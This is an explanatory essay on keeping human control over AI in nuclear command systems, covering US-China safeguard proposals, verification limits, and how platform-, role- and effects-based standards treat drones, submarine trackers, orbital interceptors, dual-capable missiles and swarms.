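In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. Neither appears to have produced an agreement on nuclear command so far. Earlier that month, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had proposed what such talks might cover. Both were participants in an unofficial dialogue between the countries. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes their proposals.

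Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding by itself whether to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. He wants the two governments to share a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

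Both proposals cover attacks on a rival's NC3, which the existing promises leave out. A state could keep people in charge of every stage of its own nuclear command and still release software that breaks into its rival's. But requiring a person to initiate the attack may not be enough. An officer might authorise an AI program to disable a conventional air-defence network, and the program might then follow a connection from that network into a nuclear warning system. The officer would have initiated the operation without knowing where it would lead. The rule would need to forbid the program from entering certain systems, and the officer would need to know which systems those were. A rival may be unwilling to identify them, because an attacker could also use the list to choose targets.

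Jiang's other main proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Reuters cites, doubts that the two countries' existing military hotline is useful. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. Freeman says Chinese officers will not talk until their top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

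A hotline would help more if governments agreed beforehand on what duty officers could say without permission. They might let an officer acknowledge a message and confirm that an investigation had begun. That would give the other government a reason to wait, although it would not prove that an attack was accidental.

### Turning the promise into rules

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in the November issue of the Arms Control Association's journal, argues that human authority over nuclear launches will be meaningful only if states turn that principle into operational safeguards. The association's researchers had already suggested several such safeguards.

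One proposal is a "firebreak" between warning and launch. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang propose separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. A program could then report an attack but not send a launch order. Kimball also wants a physical disconnection, and would keep AI out of selecting nuclear targets, both in war plans and after nuclear weapons have been used. A firebreak would stop a software error from launching a missile directly, but a person could still believe a false report and pass it on, so officers would still need independent evidence.

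Su and colleagues offer a wider set of options in their 2025 study for SIPRI:

- **A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons.** To prevent states from evading it by calling a weapon conventional, the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either kind of warhead.
- **Hotlines for AI-related operations.** These would build on the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and a 2013 link for cyber incidents.
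- **National declarations.** Each government would explain how it intends to use AI in its nuclear forces, perhaps with an endorsement by the UN Security Council.
- **Rules of behaviour.** States would agree on how AI-enabled forces operate near each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for warships in 1972 and for other dangerous military activities in 1989.
- **Domestic standards.** Regulators would impose stricter requirements on riskier uses of AI, even in classified programmes, much as the European Union does for civilian AI.

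The ban would be very restrictive if it covered all platforms that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. The American B-21 bomber is one, so the United States might have to give up flying it autonomously even on conventional missions. A ban limited to aircraft actually carrying nuclear weapons would be less restrictive, but a rival watching a B-21 take off could not tell which kind was on board.

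Hotlines are too slow when leaders have only seconds to assess an incoming missile, and no technology will change that. In May 2025, India fired supersonic BrahMos missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody could explain an AI error by telephone in that time. A rule against firing such missiles near nuclear command sites would offer more protection than a hotline, although India would have to give up some military targets.

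Rules of behaviour may be the most practical of these options between rivals, because they apply to actions that the other side has some chance of seeing. Su and colleagues mention a 2023 test by Australia, Britain and the United States of AI that analyses sonar data to find Chinese submarines. China could not inspect the algorithm, but it might notice an uncrewed vessel following one of its missile submarines. If a rule required vessels to keep a certain distance, China could complain of a specific violation.

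### What an outsider could check

States have long verified limits on nuclear forces by counting large objects. Kimball favours a freeze on strategic launchers partly because satellites and other remote means could monitor it. By his count, Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 launchers, China has about 550, including empty silos, and Britain and France together have about 96. AI software has no comparable visible sign. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons.

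An outsider could still learn something at each step of an inspection, but each step would leave a gap:

1. **From a distance**, an analyst could read official policies, budgets and contracts, and watch command posts and exercises. This could show that a state was buying AI for its nuclear forces, but not what officers let it do.
2. **Inside a command post**, an inspector could see how many people were on duty and whether two of them had to turn keys. The keys would prove little if another computer could send the same order by a different route.
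3. **With access to the equipment**, an inspector could check a firebreak by confirming that no cable ran from the warning computer to the launch system. The state might have a hidden connection elsewhere.
4. **With access to the software**, an inspector could look for a function that issued orders. The same program might recommend a launch in one setting and order it in another, and the owner could install a new version after the inspector left.

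Full access to the software would show a rival how to deceive or disable it, so no government is likely to grant that access. This is one reason Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, regards international agreements as a difficult way to limit AI in nuclear forces. A firebreak between warning and launch is easier to inspect than a program because it is a physical object, but proving that a country has no other connection between the two would require access to its whole nuclear command, control and communications system.

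Weaker evidence could still be useful. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival lets software assess warnings with no real human check. If the rival would issue the same reassuring declaration either way, the declaration should not change the estimate. But suppose the rival invites observers to an exercise in which officers must catch a planted false alarm, and they catch it. If success is twice as likely in a state that keeps a real human check as in one that doesn't, the chance that the rival has one rises from 50% to 67%. Three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would raise it to 89%, but they would count for much less if the rival had staged all three for the same audience.

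Declarations become more informative when governments have to repeat them, because observers can compare the wording. The American reports of 2022 and 2026 both cover "informing" as well as "executing" a decision. If a later report dropped "informing", allies and legislators could ask whether software had taken over warning assessment, though they might not learn much from the answer. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in NC3 in February 2025, the British Ministry of Defence replied that research to understand and reduce the risks was under way.

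Incident reports can be more persuasive because they contain embarrassing facts. The Senate report on the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 described how officers had compared their data and rejected the warnings. A similar report on an AI error could record what the software had output, who had doubted it and how long the correction took. Kimball wants governments to report regularly on their AI tools to a standing group of experts, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also calls for independent audits. A government could withhold its worst incidents, and it might fear that publishing the rest would help an enemy cause similar ones.

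### The value of a promise that nobody can verify

Critics can argue that a promise is empty if a state can break it undetected. Saltini and Pan, whom Su and colleagues quote, say that commitments to human control without benchmarks offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Such a promise might even do harm if legislators believed it had solved the problem.

However, a state may keep a promise for reasons other than inspection. Singer thinks no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or later. Leaders have good reason to keep a software error from starting a war that might kill them, and they want to make the decision themselves. The strict hierarchy that makes Chinese officers slow to answer a hotline also gives China's leaders little reason to let a program make the much larger decision to launch nuclear weapons.

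A state that automated launch in secret would also lose part of the benefit, because an automated threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. But a secret system could still reassure the state's own leaders that retaliation would follow even if they were dead, which is partly why Soviet leaders built Perimeter. A government that fears a disarming strike therefore has the strongest reason to break a promise not to automate launch, and a rival can reduce that temptation by not threatening the government's retaliatory forces.

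Self-interest offers much less protection at the earlier stages. Commanders want software that can process warning data faster, and the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, referring to data analysis rather than launch decisions. But a state could gradually extend that use until officers had no practical way to question the software's results, without ever deciding to abandon human control.

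The promise is therefore most believable for authorization, where leaders already want to keep control, and least reliable for warning and decision support, where they have reasons to automate. The United States and China would gain more from agreeing on three rules than from another joint statement about the final decision, which would add little. The rules would require that officers be able to see the original sensor data, that two independent sources support any warning of attack, and that each government tell the other when an AI error has changed the alert level of its nuclear forces. Neither government could fully verify the other's compliance with the first two rules. The third would be easier to check because satellites can often detect the movement of bombers and missile launchers, and either government could ask the other to explain such movements.

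## Systems that are neither clearly tactical nor clearly strategic

Governments have one set of rules for conventional weapons and make separate promises about nuclear command, but some systems fall between the two. A small drone can destroy a nuclear bomber, and a weapon that armies call tactical can carry a nuclear warhead. Whether such a system is acceptable may depend on which of three standards a regulator applies:

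- A **platform-based** standard judges the system by its own features, such as its autonomy, size, range and warhead.
- A **role-based** standard judges it by its mission, and is stricter for strategic missions than for tactical ones.
- An **effects-based** standard judges it by the harm that its use or failure could cause, including through an opponent's response.

### Small drones against nuclear bombers

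On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked air bases across Russia in Operation Spiderweb. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that Ukrainian agents smuggled small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on lorries. Russian drivers who knew nothing of the plan parked the lorries near the bases. The SBU then opened the cabin roofs by remote control and launched 117 drones, each worth $600 to $1,000. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an attack on a fifth base, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way there.

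Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts seven Tu-95 heavy bombers and four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers destroyed, based on satellite images. According to Kyiv Post, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, claimed that the aircraft were only damaged and that Russia would restore them.

People controlled most or all of the attack. Pilots in Ukraine flew the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, while an open-source autopilot kept each drone steady when the signal lagged. According to *Head of the SBU revealed some details*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the head of the SBU said that every pilot had a specific aircraft to target. The SBU also said that drones used AI to continue along a planned route when they lost their signal.

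The evidence for AI in the final dive is weaker. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web Shows Future Drone Warfare* cites reports that Ukraine trained algorithms on images of Russian aircraft in its museums. CSIS thinks AI probably helped pilots hit weak points such as fuel tanks, but CEPA's *Ukraine Attack The Spider’s Web Still Needs Humans* found no direct evidence that it did. Even if some drones finished their attacks alone, a person had chosen the aircraft beforehand, so those drones would be semi-autonomous under the American definition, like a heat-seeking missile.

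The criteria conflict for Spiderweb because its drones were easy to control and each could do little damage, but their targets belonged to a nuclear force. Under its 2024 doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons if an adversary's actions against critical infrastructure would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, or if it has reliable data that a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones has crossed its border. Spiderweb's drones took off inside Russia, so they arguably did not meet the second condition.

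Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The Kremlin confirmed that Putin had told Trump that Russia would retaliate, and a spokesman said the military would decide when (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Confirms Putin Raised Retaliation to Ukraine’s Airbase Attacks*, 2025). Russia then launched record drone and missile attacks on Ukraine (Harvard Gazette, *Why U.S. should be worried about Ukrainian attack on Russian warplanes*, 2025). It also moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka, in the far east. On 11 June, Ryabkov said that the attack had not significantly affected Russia's nuclear deterrent (Kyiv Independent, *Russia’s nuclear deterrent against US not 'significantly' affected by Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb*).

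Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the attack as a failure of deterrence, because Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Starchak (2025) gives two reasons for Russia's restraint in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*. First, the loss was small, at a little over 1% of Russia's strategic nuclear carriers. Heavy bombers make up 12% to 13% of those carriers, and the seven Tu-95s lost were about a tenth of the heavy bombers. Second, Russia had used these bombers for years to fire conventional cruise missiles, first in Syria and then in Ukraine, so they had in practice become conventional weapons.

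The outcome is still weak evidence that such attacks are safe. If the chance of a nuclear response had been one in five, there would still have been no such response four times out of five. Starchak's reasons also apply more to bombers than to other targets. He warns that similar operations could target missile submarines in port. Those submarines carry about 39% of Russia's deployed strategic warheads, by Kristensen and colleagues' figures, and Russia does not use them to bomb Ukrainian cities.

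The drones would easily pass a platform-based standard because they were small and a person chose each target. A role-based standard would classify the mission as strategic and require approval from national leaders. The mission seems to have had that approval, since President Zelensky was reportedly closely involved. An effects-based standard would permit the raid on bombers that were attacking Ukraine, but probably not the same raid on docked missile submarines or on a radar that warns of nuclear attack.

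### Uncrewed vessels that follow missile submarines

An unarmed, uncrewed vessel can threaten a nuclear force by following its ballistic-missile submarines. In 2016, the US Defense Department's research agency launched *Sea Hunter*, an uncrewed ship designed to follow quiet diesel-electric submarines for months at a time. The US Navy has since used it mainly for experiments. There appears to be no public evidence that an uncrewed vessel has followed a ballistic-missile submarine throughout a patrol.

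The Arms Control Association describes speculation that swarms of drone submarines could wait in important sea passages for an opponent's missile submarines. It considers the sensors too immature to make submarines easy to find across the oceans. Lidar searches the water with lasers, and magnetic detectors measure the distortion a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, but navies have not yet mastered either for this purpose. The association expects mobile launchers on land to become vulnerable sooner, because drones, satellites and radars can be used together to track them.

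Following a submarine is harder than detecting it once. If a tracker had a 95% chance of keeping contact each day, its chance of keeping contact for 30 straight days would be about 21%. An attacker would need to know the position of every submarine at sea at the same moment.

The size of the fleet therefore matters. If each submarine had a 50% chance of being followed at a given time, independently of the others, a state with four at sea would have about a 6% chance of all four being followed, while a state with one would have a 50% chance. Britain promises to keep at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times and has no other nuclear force of its own. If a rival found a way to track every submarine, the chances would no longer be independent, and even a large fleet would be at risk.

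An uncrewed vessel that tracks a missile submarine threatens the owner's ability to retaliate, because the submarine survives by hiding. Once a rival knows where it is, an aircraft or another submarine can attack it. The owner cannot tell whether the tracker is collecting information or preparing for that attack. The two vessels could also collide, and the Arms Control Association warns that during an alert a government might mistake accidental damage to a nuclear delivery system for the start of a pre-emptive attack. The owner may also be quicker to sink the tracker because it has no crew.

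American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War without starting a war, and a navy can argue that it should know the position of weapons that could destroy its country's cities. But attack submarines are so expensive that no navy could assign one to every target for long, a limit that cheap trackers might remove.

An autonomous vessel that only tracks submarines would almost automatically pass a platform-based standard. It engages no target, so neither the American directive nor the text that the CCW's experts agreed on in 2026 would cover it. Under a role-based standard, its classification would depend on which submarine it was following. It has a tactical role when it protects a convoy, but that role becomes strategic if the submarine carries nuclear missiles, and the vessel's software may not be able to tell one type of submarine from another.

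The effects-based verdict would be the strictest here. A navy could use trackers to protect its ships, but it would have to program them to stop following any submarine they identified as a missile submarine and keep them away from the ports where those submarines are based. An opponent could not easily verify compliance in the open ocean, though it might notice a group of trackers outside its own port.

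### Missile defence and interceptors in orbit

Like a ship's gun, a missile defence protects people and has little time to act, but it can also weaken an opponent's ability to retaliate. Golden Dome, the American plan for a national missile defence, combines weapons on the ground with interceptors in orbit. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts the plan's cost at $185 billion.

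In April 2026, the US Space Force awarded 12 companies up to $3.2 billion to develop three kinds of space-based interceptor:

- **Boost-phase** interceptors would hit a missile while its engines are burning.
- **Mid-course** interceptors would hit it, or the warheads it has released, as they coast through space.
- **Glide-phase** interceptors would hit hypersonic vehicles that manoeuvre on their way to a target.

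None of the interceptors is in service. By August 2026, all 12 companies had passed the first of four tests, which covered designs and components, according to ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein*. Flight tests are due to start in 2027, and the last test, in 2029, would require an interceptor to find and destroy a missile in flight. The programme's director has said the decision on production will depend on whether the interceptors are affordable and can be built in large numbers. In November 2026, the deputy director said work was continuing with money from the previous budget year, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

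The Pentagon does not appear to have disclosed whether a person would approve each launch of a Golden Dome interceptor. JNS's *US Space Force awards Golden Dome prototype contracts* relays a Reuters report that fire-control stations will combine signals from satellites and help interceptors to launch and find their targets. Boost-phase defence would be difficult without an automatic mode, because a long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and detecting and reaching the missile would take up most of that time. Mid-course defence leaves more time for human approval, because a warhead may coast for 20 minutes.

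Some of the usual criteria favour autonomous missile interceptors. They normally destroy objects rather than people, and they might stop a single ballistic missile that another country had launched by accident and could not recall. Their worst direct error might be to shoot down a space rocket with astronauts on board, since rockets and missiles look alike early in flight.

The risk of escalation is an argument against missile defences. Putin presented Poseidon as a response to American missile defences, and Kristensen and colleagues write that fear of those defences also seems to be one motive for modernizing the rest of Russia's nuclear forces. In 2025, Russia and China jointly criticised Golden Dome as destabilising.

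Even a modest American missile defence could worry rival nuclear states, because it would face fewer warheads after an American first strike. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads. A defence that could stop 80 warheads would stop about 4% of a full Russian attack. But if an American surprise attack had already destroyed 95% of the force, Russia would have about 90 warheads left, and the same defence could stop nearly nine in ten of them. It would matter even more against North Korea, which has about 60 warheads in total.

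The United States can argue that it wants protection against small attacks, not an advantage over Russia, but this is harder to demonstrate for weapons in orbit than on the ground. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so interceptors meant for North Korean missiles may also pass over Russian and Chinese ones. Because the interceptors keep moving, only a small part of the fleet would be within reach of any launch site at a given moment, and the United States would need many more interceptors than the number of missiles it hoped to stop.

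Opponents may respond to missile defences by adding warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that states put several warheads on one missile partly to overwhelm defences. One such missile can threaten up to 10 silos, which may tempt the other side to launch its own missiles early in a crisis rather than lose them.

Under a platform-based standard, the interceptors would probably pass because they are defensive and attack objects rather than people. Under a role-based standard, the system might be treated as leniently as a ship's gun because it is a fast defence, or it could fail because its role is plainly strategic. The American directive exempts some supervised defences of crewed bases, ships and vehicles from senior review, but it is not obvious that the exemption extends to the defence of a whole country.

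An effects-based standard would judge whether interceptors may fire automatically separately from how many a country may deploy. Automatic fire at a confirmed missile may be acceptable even though a fleet of interceptors large enough to threaten a rival's ability to retaliate is not. Requiring human approval for each shot would not remove that threat, because it depends on the number of interceptors. An agreed limit on that number might be needed.

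### Dual-capable missiles and "tactical" nuclear weapons

Kristensen and Korda list five states with missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads: China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have aircraft that can deliver both. These systems are cheaper than separate conventional and nuclear ones, and they make an opponent's planning harder.

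Dual-capable missiles, which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, usually have little autonomy because people choose the target before launch. But an opponent may not know which warhead is on board. If it attacks the launchers in a conventional war, it risks destroying part of a nuclear force, and if it detects an incoming missile, it has to guess what the missile carries.

This uncertainty would affect both autonomous weapons and warning software. A loitering munition could recognise a Russian Iskander launcher by its shape, but the launcher would look the same whether its missile was nuclear or conventional. Similarly, a classifier could track a missile perfectly and still be unable to identify its warhead. Better recognition software would not help if the sensors cannot detect the difference.

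Recent wars provide some reassurance. Russia has fired several types of dual-capable missile at Ukraine, and neither Ukraine nor its allies treated these strikes as nuclear attacks. One of the missiles was the Oreshnik, which can carry at least six warheads and was first used in November 2024. In May 2025, India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both governments took steps to keep the conflict conventional.

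After hundreds of conventional strikes, a defender is less likely to mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, but more likely to miss a real nuclear attack. A country attacked on the first day of a war would have no such record to go by.

Short-range nuclear weapons raise a different problem, because they are called "tactical" for their range or yield. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,794 non-strategic warheads, or roughly 40% of its stockpile. These include warheads for torpedoes, depth charges, anti-aircraft missiles and land-attack missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that no arms control agreement limits the dual-capable systems that could deliver such weapons.

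Yield is a poor guide to whether a nuclear weapon is tactical or strategic. The American B61-12 bomb counts as non-strategic, but its largest yield is reportedly 50 kilotons, about three times that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Range is a poor guide too. Many of Russia's potential targets are close to its borders, so a short-range missile could destroy a neighbour's capital as thoroughly as an intercontinental one.

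Supporters of tactical nuclear weapons argue that a threat of limited nuclear use may be more credible than a threat to destroy cities. Russia sees these weapons as a way to offset NATO's stronger conventional forces. A nuclear depth charge used against a submarine far from shore might also kill fewer people than a conventional air raid. But the first nuclear explosion in a war would cross a threshold that every nuclear-armed state considers important, and the state that caused it could not control the response.

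Under a platform-based standard, officials would have to classify every dual-capable missile as nuclear, which would restrict many ordinary conventional attacks, or as conventional, which would ignore the danger. A role-based standard would allow conventional missions and correctly treat nuclear ones as strictly as other strategic uses, but only if officials disregarded the label "tactical". If they took the label literally, they might apply rules meant for a battlefield rocket to a 50-kiloton bomb.

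An effects-based standard would apply the strictest rules to every nuclear warhead, whatever its range. For conventional use of a dual-capable missile, acceptability would depend on how an opponent might interpret the launch. One warhead fired at a bridge after months of similar strikes could meet the standard, but a large salvo towards a capital or a nuclear command post at the start of a war would not. Autonomous munitions that hunt for missile launchers would need a person to confirm each target, since that person might have intelligence about the launcher's unit that the munition lacks.

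### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

A small drone with a few hundred grams of explosive is among the least destructive weapons an army has, but ten thousand of them could kill thousands of people. The security researcher Zachary Kallenborn argued in 2020 that large armed swarms without human control should count as weapons of mass destruction, because of the harm they could cause and their poor ability to distinguish civilians from soldiers.

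The argument depends on autonomy removing a limit on how many drones an attacker can use. Suppose half of 10,000 drones reach a target and each kills one person. If every drone needs a pilot, the attacker has to recruit and train 10,000 pilots to kill 5,000 people. If the drones choose their own victims, a few dozen people might be enough. Smaller groups could then carry out such an attack, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse to take part.

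Such swarms do not seem to exist yet. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes Russian and Ukrainian drones that use machine learning for tasks such as navigation and locking on to a target, but still need an operator for general guidance, such as identifying the target. Flying many drones at once is easier than making each one choose well, so an army that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

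Opponents of classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction point to a definition that a UN commission adopted in 1948. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, as well as future weapons with comparable destructive effects. If it takes two drones to kill one person, an attacker would need 200,000 drones to kill 100,000 people. A swarm also leaves no fallout and can attack tanks instead of people, and a commander with a working link could stop it during an attack.

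Conventional weapons have killed on that scale. In March 1945, American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with incendiaries. International law does not class incendiaries as weapons of mass destruction. Supporters of Kallenborn's view could reply that the raid took around 300 bombers and thousands of airmen, whereas autonomy might allow a much smaller force to kill as many people.

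The label could also give Russia an additional justification for using nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use in response to an attack with "other types of weapons of mass destruction", and a swarm attack on a Russian army base could qualify if governments agreed that large swarms belonged in that category.

A platform-based standard would permit each drone in a swarm of 10,000, and therefore the whole swarm. A role-based standard would probably permit the swarm too if it attacked troops in a local battle. Only an effects-based standard would cover the combined harm, including the chance that a flaw in shared software makes all the drones fail together.

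Limiting swarms directly seems better than calling them weapons of mass destruction. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC proposes, would cover the swarms that Kallenborn fears most, but not those that attack only ships or tanks. A limit on the number of weapons that one person may release would cover those. It would have to apply to a whole operation, because a commander could otherwise divide a swarm of 1,000 into ten swarms of 100.

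### Target, scale and the opponent's view

Labelling systems tactical or strategic by their role fails in these cases. The tracker's role can change during its mission, and missile defence has a defensive purpose but a strategic effect. "Tactical" nuclear weapons are named for their range or yield rather than their role. Each drone in a swarm may have a tactical role even though the swarm as a whole could do strategic damage. Role works better for Spiderweb, but it does not distinguish a raid on bombers from a raid on missile submarines.

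Three other considerations explain more of the differences:

| Case | Target | Scale | Opponent's likely view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones against bombers | Nuclear-capable aircraft in conventional use | About 1% of strategic carriers lost | Serious, but not a threat to retaliation |
| Submarine trackers | A force that survives by hiding | Most serious if every submarine at sea is followed | Possible preparation for a first strike |
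| Orbital interceptors | Missiles in flight | Depends on how many interceptors are in orbit | A threat if combined with a first strike |
| Dual-capable missiles and short-range nuclear weapons | Anything from a bridge to a capital | From one conventional warhead to a nuclear explosion | Uncertain until impact if the warhead is unknown |
| Large swarms | Troops, vehicles or civilians | Thousands of small weapons together | Depends on the target and the number |

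The target is usually the easiest of the three to assess, because a commander can rule out a radar or a submarine base before launch. But the target alone is not always enough to classify a system. A tracker could make a rival doubt its own ability to retaliate even though it destroys nothing, and so could an orbital interceptor, even if it never fires.

Scale helps with both, and an outsider can sometimes count interceptors or vessels. But it is hard to decide where to set the limit, because no calculation gives the exact number of interceptors at which Russia or China would lose confidence in its deterrent, and each may choose a worst-case estimate.

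The opponent's view of what is strategic matters most for escalation, but it is the least reliable guide. Before Ukraine's Spiderweb raid on Russian bombers, an analyst who relied only on Russia's published doctrine might have considered the attack far too dangerous. A state also has reason to exaggerate what would provoke it. If armed forces avoided everything a rival called strategic, Russia could have protected the bombers it was using against Ukraine by declaring them strategic.

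An assessor should compare what a rival says with what it does, including how it uses the threatened weapons and how it has reacted to earlier attacks. Where the evidence conflicts, the assessor should be more cautious when a mistake could do more harm. Ukraine could justify some risk in attacking bombers that were launching missiles at its cities. A navy that follows another country's last hidden submarine in peacetime has much less to gain, and misjudging the reaction could lead to nuclear war.
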